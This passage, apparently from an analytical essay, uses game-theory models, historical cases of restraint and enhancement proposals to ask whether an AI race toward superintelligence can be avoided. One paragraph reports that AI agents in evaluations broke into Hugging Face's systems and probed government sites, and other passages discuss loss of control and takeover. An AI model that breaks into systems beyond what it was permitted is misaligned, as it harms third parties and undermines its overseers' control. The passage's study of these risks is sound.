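If your rival holds back, racing now lowers your payoff from 0 to −0.5. Neither player can gain by starting alone, so mutual restraint is stable without a treaty or outside enforcement. But mutual racing is stable too. If your rival races, the harm will come whatever you do, and racing at least gets you the benefit.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one tenant lights candles, though, the other's choice makes no difference to whether the house burns, so the other might as well light candles too. Conitzer finds it hard to see why two people would end up in this situation, except by habit. Perhaps they always lit tiny, harmless candles, and today the shop has only very large ones. He suggests that AI companies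 may similarly expect one another to push ahead with recursive self-improvement because they have always pushed ahead with everything else.

A player's better choice in this game depends on how likely they think their rival is to hold back. Restraint is better only if that probability is above 1/*r*, which is two-thirds when *r* is 1.5 and one-third when *r* is 3. So restraint requires less trust when the technology is more dangerous.

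Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions about harm. With *r* at 1.5, the game still has both stable outcomes if a second project adds less than two-thirds as much harm as the first. If it adds more, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

### Beliefs about danger, and ways of checking

In both games, racing against a rival who holds back is worthwhile only if *r* is below 1. Nobody has measured *r*, so the players' choices depend on what they believe it to be. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most people would have put *r* much higher than 1.5. His working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with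 space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes, from a better hacker to a mind whose actions nobody could understand.

Suppose one company believes that *r* is 0.25 and another that it is 1.5. The first will race in either game. The second will hold back if the harms add up, but otherwise it will race too, because the harm it fears is coming anyway. The least worried competitor can therefore start a race that everybody joins.

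Verification helps in both games. In the second, a player will hold back if confident enough that the other is doing the same, and inspections could provide that confidence. In the first, knowing that your rival has stopped is no reason to stop, but inspections could still deter cheating. Suppose a cheat who gets caught loses the head start, because the other player then races too. The cheat gets 0.25 if undetected and −0.5 if caught, so cheating is worse on average than holding back once the chance of being caught is above one-third.

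Inspectors could enforce a limit on the largest training runs more easily than a limit on AI research by AI systems. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but a better algorithm can fit in a short file, and AI systems doing research might make rapid progress on computers that a company already has. It also isn't clear what would count as breaking the second limit, since AI already does part of the work of building AI. Conitzer notes that defining a red line could make the decision clearer.

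### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states trying to build superintelligence. In its model, a state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and avoids this risk. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm of the catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale.

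For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following results.

| Situation | Racing is the only stable outcome | Racing and pausing are both stable | Pausing is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and speed largely decides who wins | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| The same, but twice as much uncertainty about who will win | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |
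| The loser still gets 30% of the value of winning | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |

A government that expected a catastrophe to kill its whole population would presumably put *C* far above 8.9 and pause regardless of what its rival did, but one that saw loss of control as an expensive accident might put *C* below 1 and race.

If one state is well ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and *C* is 2. In the first situation in the table, the leader's best choice is to pause and the other state's is to race. Racing while the leader pauses raises the other state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

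Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the 2023 executive order that required American developers to share safety test results with the government. This evidence is rather one-sided. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the poll did not measure opinion in China. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

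The model also shows less about avoiding a singularity than its title suggests. In the model, a stable pause only delays superintelligence. One of the states still eventually builds it, but more slowly and without the risk of catastrophe. To avoid superintelligence altogether, the states would have to prefer never building it to building it safely, and the model doesn't include that option.

### How dangerous a race would be

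Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, also assume that some team will win the race, and ask how many precautions the winner will have taken. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no disaster, the AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

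If no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely, while a large *μ* makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
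|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close they are to each other, because the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead of a strong second. This complicates verification, since an inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping its promises may also reveal how advanced the rival is. But secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. An inspector might do better to report only whether a company has crossed an agreed limit.

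### Inevitability as a reason to race

Fisher and Severini argue that the belief in inevitability creates some of the competitive pressure used to justify that belief. States and companies that think artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across many kinds of task, is inevitable will do almost anything to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Ross (2019), in *Transhumanism*, makes a similar point about Kurzweil's forecasts, which he regards as a kind of faith that creates momentum in the present.

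Conitzer's second game shows how this could work. If two players each think there is an 80% chance that the other will hold back, both hold back, and each turns out to be right. If an influential book persuades them that the chance is only 50%, both race and are right again, even though the technology and its dangers have not changed.

In the first game, though, changing expectations has no effect, because racing is the best choice even against a rival who is sure to hold back. Believing in an impossible technology doesn't make it work either. So Fisher and Severini's point is strongest for people who think AI is dangerous enough to harm the winner, and it has little force for those who think AI is safe. People in the first group may help start a race by telling everybody that it can't be stopped.

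### Cloned children and edited children

Vinge's third step, that somebody will always take an advantage, is a claim about how people behave, and there are real cases to compare it with.

Cloning a person is probably possible. Dolly the sheep, cloned in 1996, took 277 attempts, but in 2018 a Chinese team reported cloning two macaque monkeys after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. There are still no known human clones, and the law is only part of the reason. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, but the 2005 United Nations declaration against it isn't binding, and the United States has no federal law against it. The main reason is that hardly anybody has much to gain. A clone would give parents little that another baby wouldn't, apart from a genetic copy of somebody, and a doctor who tried it would risk producing dead or disabled children and ending their own career.

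Animal cloning continued throughout, and companies now clone dogs and cats for their owners. People have therefore pursued the field for thirty years without taking one particular step that it made easier. This is a counterexample to the idea that continued research must lead to everything it makes possible, though thirty years isn't very long by the standards of Bostrom's conjecture.

The case of edited children is less reassuring because one scientist defied the consensus, although no race followed. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to edit embryos for pregnancy, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had secretly done it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the Russian health ministry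 called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

This restraint was easier to maintain partly because an edited baby requires a fertility clinic, a willing couple and nine months, so it is fairly hard to hide, and doctors can lose their licences. Most couples who want to avoid an inherited disease can also select embryos without editing them. But the restraint may be weakening. Editing tools have become more precise, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to work towards editing embryos, with the stated aim of preventing disease.

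Neither case closely resembles AI. An edited or cloned child would bring a state no military advantage and a company little revenue for years, whereas a better AI model can earn billions within months. Biological weapons are a harder test, because governments once thought them militarily useful. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, which Vinge would not have expected. The Soviet Union acted more as he would have expected. It signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it.

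Embryo editing most resembles AI in that permitted work makes the forbidden step easier. Better fertility treatment helps people who want to edit embryos, just as better programming tools help people who want AI to design its successor. Proposals to hold back superintelligent AI while enhancing people need a restraint that lasts under this pressure, with far more money at stake than in cloning.

### The race in 2026

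In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is an example of Vinge's fourth step. It also fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is well ahead can pause but one with a close rival may not be able to.

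Conitzer lists several newer companies whose main purpose is recursive self-improvement, including one called Recursive. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, as writing that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

But both companies stopped some of their work that summer. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which resumed on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again, and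 the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are hard to explain if competitors always take every advantage, since none depended on a rival stopping too. They make sense if the companies believed that continuing would harm them, as in the game where the winner suffers. But all of the pauses followed incidents, most were short, and the companies meant to resume afterwards. They show that a company will stop when its own systems do something alarming, but not that it would hold back for decades.

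On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators slow a company down relatively little. The other two proposals could slow it down a great deal, and Anthropic was waiting for others before acting on them. This behavior is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with companies being ready to slow down as soon as they can trust one another.

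After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. None of these measures limits what anyone may build, though two states that wanted a limit would need something like them first.

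The people calling for restraint still have to agree on what they want. Conitzer's working group in October ended with a long spreadsheet of conditions, and one person assigned to the group refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any list that would be good enough. A pause is harder to negotiate without an agreed condition for ending it, because each side has to guess how long the pause would last.

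### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his field, objected to all claims that a technology is inevitable. A post on a blog of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quotes him as calling the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He said that people who believe a technology will come whatever they do no longer feel responsible for it. The blog's contributors disagree about whether a singularity will happen, but they all reject the claim that it must.

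A forecast can be unwelcome, and even harmful to believe, and still be true. A patient told that an illness is incurable may give up on treatment, but that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Weizenbaum described how believing in inevitability affects people, and this can't show that Vinge was mistaken.

But the race differs from the illness in two ways. First, unlike an illness, a race depends on what the people in it believe, because they act on their beliefs about one another. Second, even a true forecast wouldn't excuse the people who carry it out. If ten soldiers in a firing squad each say that the prisoner would have died without their bullet, each is right, but together they have still killed him. Similarly, an engineer may be right that somebody else would have built the machine, but that wouldn't excuse the engineer.

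Vinge's argument shows that anyone who tries to hold AI back will face strong, lasting pressure to give in, and that this pressure will grow as the technology becomes cheaper. To show that they must give in, he would have to show that racing is the best choice for every competitor at every stage, regardless of what it believes about the danger or how well it can check on its rivals. Racing stops being the best choice for all of them once enough competitors believe that even the winner would be harmed and have good reason to think their rivals will hold back.

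## Enhancing people first while superintelligent AI is held back

Some of the people most worried about superintelligent AI propose that governments halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence, and that people use the time to raise human intelligence. More capable people would then decide whether and how to build a superintelligence.

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). They call human enhancement the most promising of several things humanity could try after shutting down the AI companies (*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website). They are very unsure it would work, but think it deserves much more investment than it gets.

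Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI trying to make AI safe and concluded that nobody is smart enough to work out how. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes enhancement through changes to the DNA that children inherit. In Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he also argues for stopping work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and stigmatizing it as much as research that makes viruses more dangerous.

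None of them expects enhanced people to keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, and compare the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody would have finished it before cars were everywhere. The proposal therefore depends on the order of events, and the argument for it has four steps:

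1. Making superintelligence safe is too hard for people as they are now.
2. Enhanced people could do it, and would still have human motives.
3. Enhancement is slow enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them.
4. A halt to AI can last until the enhanced people have finished.

### A problem too hard for present people

Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is solvable, but not by trial and error, because the first failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. People can sometimes do better, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that somebody one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and expect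 an idea to work only when it would.

The history of science gives this hope only mixed support. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people smarter than Newton and Einstein. But nobody has met such a person, so the claim that being smarter still would cure overconfidence is a guess.

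Genetic selection for IQ would raise what IQ tests measure, which may not be what alignment research lacks. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen considers the objection that people need better judgement and values, not more cleverness. He replies that judgement is a difficult mental task, so more brainpower should help with it. That is plausible, though many intelligent people have terrible judgement.

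Ordinary researchers might also solve the problem if they had fifty years and no competitors. In that case, success would depend mostly on the halt, and enhancement would only reduce how long it had to last.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to do so would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. But unenhanced people couldn't fully check an enhanced researcher's answer either. They would have to trust the researcher, so enhanced people's motives matter a great deal.

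### Human motives and Vinge's elite

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would still have human brains and emotions, whereas an AI trained to sound human might have motives that nobody understands. This argument covers only modest enhancement. Vernor Vinge doubted that a mind could keep growing for thousands of years and still feel any kinship with the person it once was.

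Vinge was much less comfortable with human motives. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but he concluded that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, even where losers now usually survive and join the winners. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

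These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different disasters. A tyrant wants subjects and needs people to grow his food, so a bad human elite is more likely to oppress everybody than to kill them, while an AI might have no use for people at all. This favours Yudkowsky and Soares if the main worry is extinction, and Vinge if it is oppression. However, an elite that built an obedient superintelligence would no longer need other people's labour, so it would have less reason to keep them alive.

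Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Their appeal to biotechnologists, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of recognising who is truly kind.

This safeguard works much better with adult volunteers than with embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. With genetic methods, the organisers would have to enhance many children, see how they turned out, and recruit the altruistic ones. The others would be just as intelligent and could work for somebody else.

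Benson-Tilsen proposes to reduce the danger of an elite by making enhancement widely available. If only a few people have it, a minority with bad aims might capture it, or the few might develop bad aims. Wide access makes the majority better at restraining those who break its rules, but far more enhanced people could then work on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's "crack team" of geniuses would be easier to supervise, but closer to the elite Vinge feared.

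Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects to the programme itself, which it likens to eugenics. The comparison is unfair if it equates parents choosing among their own embryos with governments that sterilised people by force. But a government that believed human survival depended on having enough geniuses by a certain date would have a strong reason to pressure parents. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether the law should forbid enhancement or subsidise it.

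### How long the halt must last

Because generations are decades apart, mistakes in genetic enhancement are easier to correct than mistakes in AI, but the delay doesn't help people who are already enhanced. If the first enhanced people developed a serious illness at 25, doctors could avoid causing it in later generations but might be unable to cure those who already had it.

Enhancing adults would be quicker. One analysis on Yudkowsky and Soares's reading list argues that editing genes in an adult's brain might greatly raise their intelligence. Nobody has done this, and a faster method would leave less time to notice problems.

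The slower enhancement is, the longer the halt has to last. Iterated embryo selection would need about 26 years to produce its first adult researchers, even if laboratories could already do it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a large number of enhanced people would then need years or decades for their research. If the research took 20 years, the halt would have to last 46 years, or 72 if people also waited for a second generation to correct mistakes made with the first.

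| Chance each year that somebody breaks the halt | Chance that it lasts 46 years | Chance that it lasts 72 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 48% |
| 3% | 25% | 11% |

The yearly chances in this table are only assumptions, but they show how demanding the fourth step is. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement can't replace a halt. In their view, it isn't a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and enhanced researchers couldn't win a six-year race against the rest of the industry. They would close Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic first, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the closures anyway.

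Enhanced people might help the halt last. They could design better treaties and institutions, and if they were curing diseases and developing new technology themselves, there would be less reason to take risks with AI. Benson-Tilsen adds that AI researchers now dismiss many warnings because they think the critics know less than they do. Dismissing them would be harder if the critics were obviously more intelligent and better informed. But genetic methods would take at least two decades to provide any of this help, so unenhanced people would have to hold AI back until then.

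Enhancement research could also make the halt on superintelligent AI less effective. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that neuroscientists who partly work out how brains store thoughts might give AI researchers useful ideas before producing anything that helps people.

### Whether enhanced people would speed up dangerous AI

Several people have told Benson-Tilsen that enhancement would produce more intelligent people who then work on AGI. He has replied at length, though he calls his article only a first volley and leaves a full treatment of the opposing case to later parts.

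One reply applies what philosophers call the reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, then making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't really a proof. Its weak point is the premise that less intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk. Someone who thinks AI research is moving faster than safety research can consistently say that less intelligent people would be safer, because they would build dangerous AI later or never.

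His better reply is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, making nuclear fuel melt down is easier than safely getting electricity from it. AI developers can also learn from repeated failures, as long as none is lethal, while those who must make the first superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. If so, extra intelligence should help safety research more than ordinary AI development.

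That conclusion covers how much each kind of research gains from a given amount of extra intelligence, but not how many enhanced people would choose each kind. If ten of them joined AI companies for every one who worked on safety, AI development could still gain more overall. Benson-Tilsen hopes that more intelligent developers would see the danger and stop, though he acknowledges that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

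He also replies that if society turns extra intelligence into extra danger, it has a deep fault that people will probably need more intelligence to repair. He finds it a little insincere to raise the objection without working on that fault. But the objection can be correct even if the person raising it isn't working on the fault.

An effective halt would answer much of the objection, because enhanced people couldn't legally build the dangerous systems. They might still discover better algorithms, and each discovery would make the halt easier to break.

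### State risks and step risks

Whether faster human thinking makes people safer also depends on the kind of danger they face. *State vs. step risk*, a page on the EA Forum, explains a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it accumulates over time. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit Earth. A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as creating the first superintelligence. It depends mainly on how well people have prepared, not on how long the change takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

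If *s* is the state risk per year, *T* the number of years until the change, and *q* the step risk, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *q*)

In the following invented example, unenhanced people would create superintelligence after 60 years, with a 30% chance of catastrophe at that step. Enhancement doubles the speed of research. The last two columns assume different levels of state risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

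| What happens | Years until superintelligence | Step risk | Total risk if *s* is 0.2% | Total risk if *s* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 60 | 30% | 38% | 62% |
| AI and safety research both go twice as fast | 30 | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| The same, but safety gains more from intelligence | 30 | 20% | 25% | 41% |
| The same, but safety needs experience that takes time | 30 | 40% | 43% | 56% |
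| People are enhanced and AI is held back to year 60 | 60 | 10% | 20% | 51% |

When the state risk is 0.2% a year, faster thinking lowers the total risk as long as the step risk stays below about 34%. If haste raises the step risk to 40%, people would be safer without enhancement. When the state risk is 1% a year, enhancement makes people safer even at a 40% step risk, because they spend thirty fewer years exposed to the state risk.

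The state risk also determines whether the halt is worthwhile. At 0.2% a year, enhancing people and holding AI back gives the lowest total risk in the table, but at 1%, the extra thirty years of waiting add more risk than the better preparation removes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it otherwise, since a safe superintelligence could reduce most other risks.

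Bostrom thinks the state risk is currently low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on his book, reports an objection based on the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If that obstacle exists and lies in our future, the state risk could be much higher than it looks, but nobody knows whether either is true.

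The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general reason to be wary of halting technological progress. They point out that speeding up technology as a whole reduces the time people spend at each dangerous level, and that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. According to the abstract of a later version, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of growth is typically above zero if any risky technology already exists. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds the exception that faster growth increases the risk from transitions if doing twice as many risky experiments in a year more than doubles that year's danger.

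These results are evidence against stopping all technology, but much weaker evidence against enhancement first, which would stop one dangerous field while others continued. The effect on the step risk would depend on how people learn to make AI safe. If safety work mostly takes insight, enhanced people could do in 30 years what others would do in 60. If it takes long experience with real AI systems, greater intelligence can't fully replace that experience. Researchers already learn a lot about safety from experiments and accidents. During a halt they could keep studying existing systems, but they couldn't be sure that the lessons would apply to a superintelligence.

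### Preventing an AI explosion, but perhaps not a singularity

If all four steps worked, the proposal would prevent an intelligence explosion led by AI, at least until the enhanced people chose to allow one, but it would give up a large part of AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow AI that helps with biotechnology and isn't too capable, but they would close the companies that make the most capable general systems. The proposal would therefore show that such an explosion can be prevented, but not that it can be avoided while AI progress continues.

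Enhancing people first probably wouldn't prevent a singularity in Vinge's sense, since people one or two steps beyond Einstein would already be greater-than-human minds. *TheCentralArgument Map*, which sets out the arguments in Bostrom's book, lists cognitive enhancement both as preparation for superintelligence and as a dangerous path to it. In the best future Vinge could imagine, humans became their own successors, so he would probably have seen the enhancement part of this plan as a gentler singularity.

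A single round of human enhancement wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced researchers to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. If the researchers succeeded and built one, it could design its own successors. The explosion would then come later, and safely if the researchers were right about alignment.

The enhanced people might instead decide never to build a superintelligence. Their ancestors could ask them to consider this, but couldn't reliably predict their decision and might not understand their reasons. If the enhanced people concluded that no superintelligence could be safe and persuaded everyone else, a halt meant to gain time would become permanent.

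## Transhumanist futures meant to have no singularity

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to make superintelligence safe, so their plan still leads to superintelligence if it works. Some transhumanists would rather have enhancement and most of AI without superintelligence, or at least without its sudden arrival. Their designs differ a great deal, but they can be compared by which kind of singularity they avoid, what people have to give up, and what keeps them stable once somebody develops a better enhancement or a stronger AI system.

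### Max More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism, asks the question most directly in *The Non-Singular Singularity*, published in August 2025 as the second part of a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He asks whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". AC is accelerating change, IE is an intelligence explosion, and PH is almost certainly the prediction horizon, a term he used in 2002 for what Yudkowsky calls the event horizon.

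More had not published a third part by the spring of 2026, but his earlier writing suggests an answer. In the introduction to the first part, which appears in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* listing, he says that economics and other non-technical factors will slow the practical effects of AI, and he questions the supposedly immediate move to superintelligence.

More had made both points to Vernor Vinge in the 1998 discussion that Robin Hanson organised. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason why it should quickly make itself much smarter, since humans have not yet worked out how to do the same. He also thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, which work at their own pace. Businesses used computers for decades before productivity figures showed much benefit, because they first had to reorganise. He therefore expected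 a surge of progress rather than a sudden break. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting "maybe a series of surges", any of which might slow down or trail off.

Vinge replied that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, so progress might look almost vertical to humans. In a later email exchange, Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this has long been true, and that the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited growth.

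Hanson's answer supports More about the wider economy, but much less about AI research. An AI company doesn't have to reorganise a hospital or persuade a bank before it uses a new model to develop the next one. It could go through several generations of AI while other businesses were still adapting to the first. Slow institutions would then delay the effects of an intelligence explosion without preventing it. More also argues that superintelligence is hard to reach even from human-level AI. That difficulty could prevent an explosion, but this depends on the returns to AI research, which nobody has measured well.

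More's surge is also closer to a singularity than the title of his essay suggests. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More predicted a fast but continuous change from human to posthuman, probably around the middle of this century. He listed superintelligence among the features of the posthuman condition. This meets Vinge's standard for a singularity, which requires only greater-than-human minds, and More was willing to call the change a singularity.

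Max More also wrote that people as they are today would probably find posthuman life largely or completely incomprehensible, so the prediction horizon remains for anyone who stays unenhanced. He probably hopes that those who change along the way will avoid it, since he said in the same exchange that the horizon moves further out as people progress.

Under his design, people would give up almost nothing, because it relies on friction rather than rules. More opposes a pause in AI development. In a later essay, summarised by Reletter, he rejects the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a model for pausing AI. He argues that CFCs were a small, controllable problem with measurable risks, whereas AI is global and diffuse. In a January 2026 debate, described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he stressed the danger of not using AGI, which might help save everyone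 now alive from dying of ageing.

This leaves nobody with a way to slow or stop the surge if friction turns out to be weaker than More expects. He did allow in 2002 that a cultural rebellion might do so. Kurzweil disagreed, and compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around.

There is also some doubt about whether change is accelerating in the first place. A reader of More's essay pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, a fall in annual growth from about 2.1% to 1.7%. Someone, apparently More, replied that there was indeed no trend towards faster economic growth, but that AI might change this.

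### Longer lives and slightly better minds

A more cautious design would allow treatments for disease and ageing, and small improvements in memory and attention, but nothing that made anyone much more intelligent than people are now. No prominent transhumanist seems to argue for exactly this limit. Many want the treatments first, though, and Max More thought people would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

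In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) argued for long life on grounds that don't depend on greater intelligence. He thought research into extending healthy life might be among the most important work for humanity's long-term safety, because people who may still be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care what the world will be like then. Eventually there would also be people who remembered the distant past, which Vinge compared to the advantage the earliest humans got from having a few tribe members aged between 35 and 65. He answered the fear that the very old would deaden society by arguing that people have only ever known old age together with decline, so nobody knows what a vigorous 200-year-old would be like.

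The mental part of the design needs a more exact limit than "small". A government could cap the level of intelligence, so that no treatment may take anyone beyond what the ablest people reach without help. This would rule out an intelligence explosion among humans, as well as Vinge's singularity by the human route. If the government instead capped the gain at, say, ten IQ points per treatment, the most gifted people would rise above anyone who has ever lived, and if each generation of parents could add ten points to the last, five generations would add fifty.

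Under the cap, people would have to give up the most ambitious implants, brain emulation and most of the potential gains from iterated embryo selection. The cap doesn't cover AI, so a company could still build a superintelligent machine in a country that enforced it perfectly.

The cap would be hard to enforce because the same treatment can relieve an illness and improve a healthy person. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and students take it to work through the night. Suppose a company finds a drug that restores memory in people with dementia, and that healthy people who take it remember twice as much. Most governments would not ban it, so they would have to control who takes it. Sports authorities have tried this for decades with mixed results, even though athletes are few and agree to testing. Office workers are far more numerous. Some enhancements would also be undetectable,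 since no test could tell a gene variant that parents chose for their child before birth from an inherited one.

Violations of this design's restrictions would probably spread slowly, which may be tolerable. Someone who takes a forbidden treatment can't copy herself a million times, and her children would still need about twenty years to grow up.

### Strong tools without general agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes preventing the development of AI that is at once autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, while developing powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can far surpass any chemist at that task but can do nothing else, and a driverless car acts on its own but can't write a contract. To enforce the limit, Aguirre suggests caps on the computing power used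 to train and run a system, and strict legal liability for those who build AI with all three properties.

Aguirre cites the limits on human bioengineering as one precedent for refusing to build a technology, and he does not propose a transhumanist future. Transhumanists who adopt his rules for AI would want to relax those limits. If they succeeded, they would lose one of their better examples of restraint that has mostly held.

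If the rules hold, they prevent an intelligence explosion led by AI and block the machine route to Vinge's singularity. Accelerating change could continue, because good tools speed up research. People would give up AI that does whole jobs by itself, which has already become a real sacrifice. Governments would have to take agents away from companies such as OpenAI, whose researchers already use them heavily.

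People are tempted to cheat because human supervision is slow. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, the AI needs one second for each, and a person needs thirty seconds to check and approve it. The job takes over eight and a half hours if a person approves every step, and about 17 minutes if no one does. Users can also connect several narrow tools, say one that plans, one that writes code and one that sends instructions, into a system that is general and autonomous even though none of its parts is. Regulators would therefore have to inspect what users assemble as well as what companies sell.

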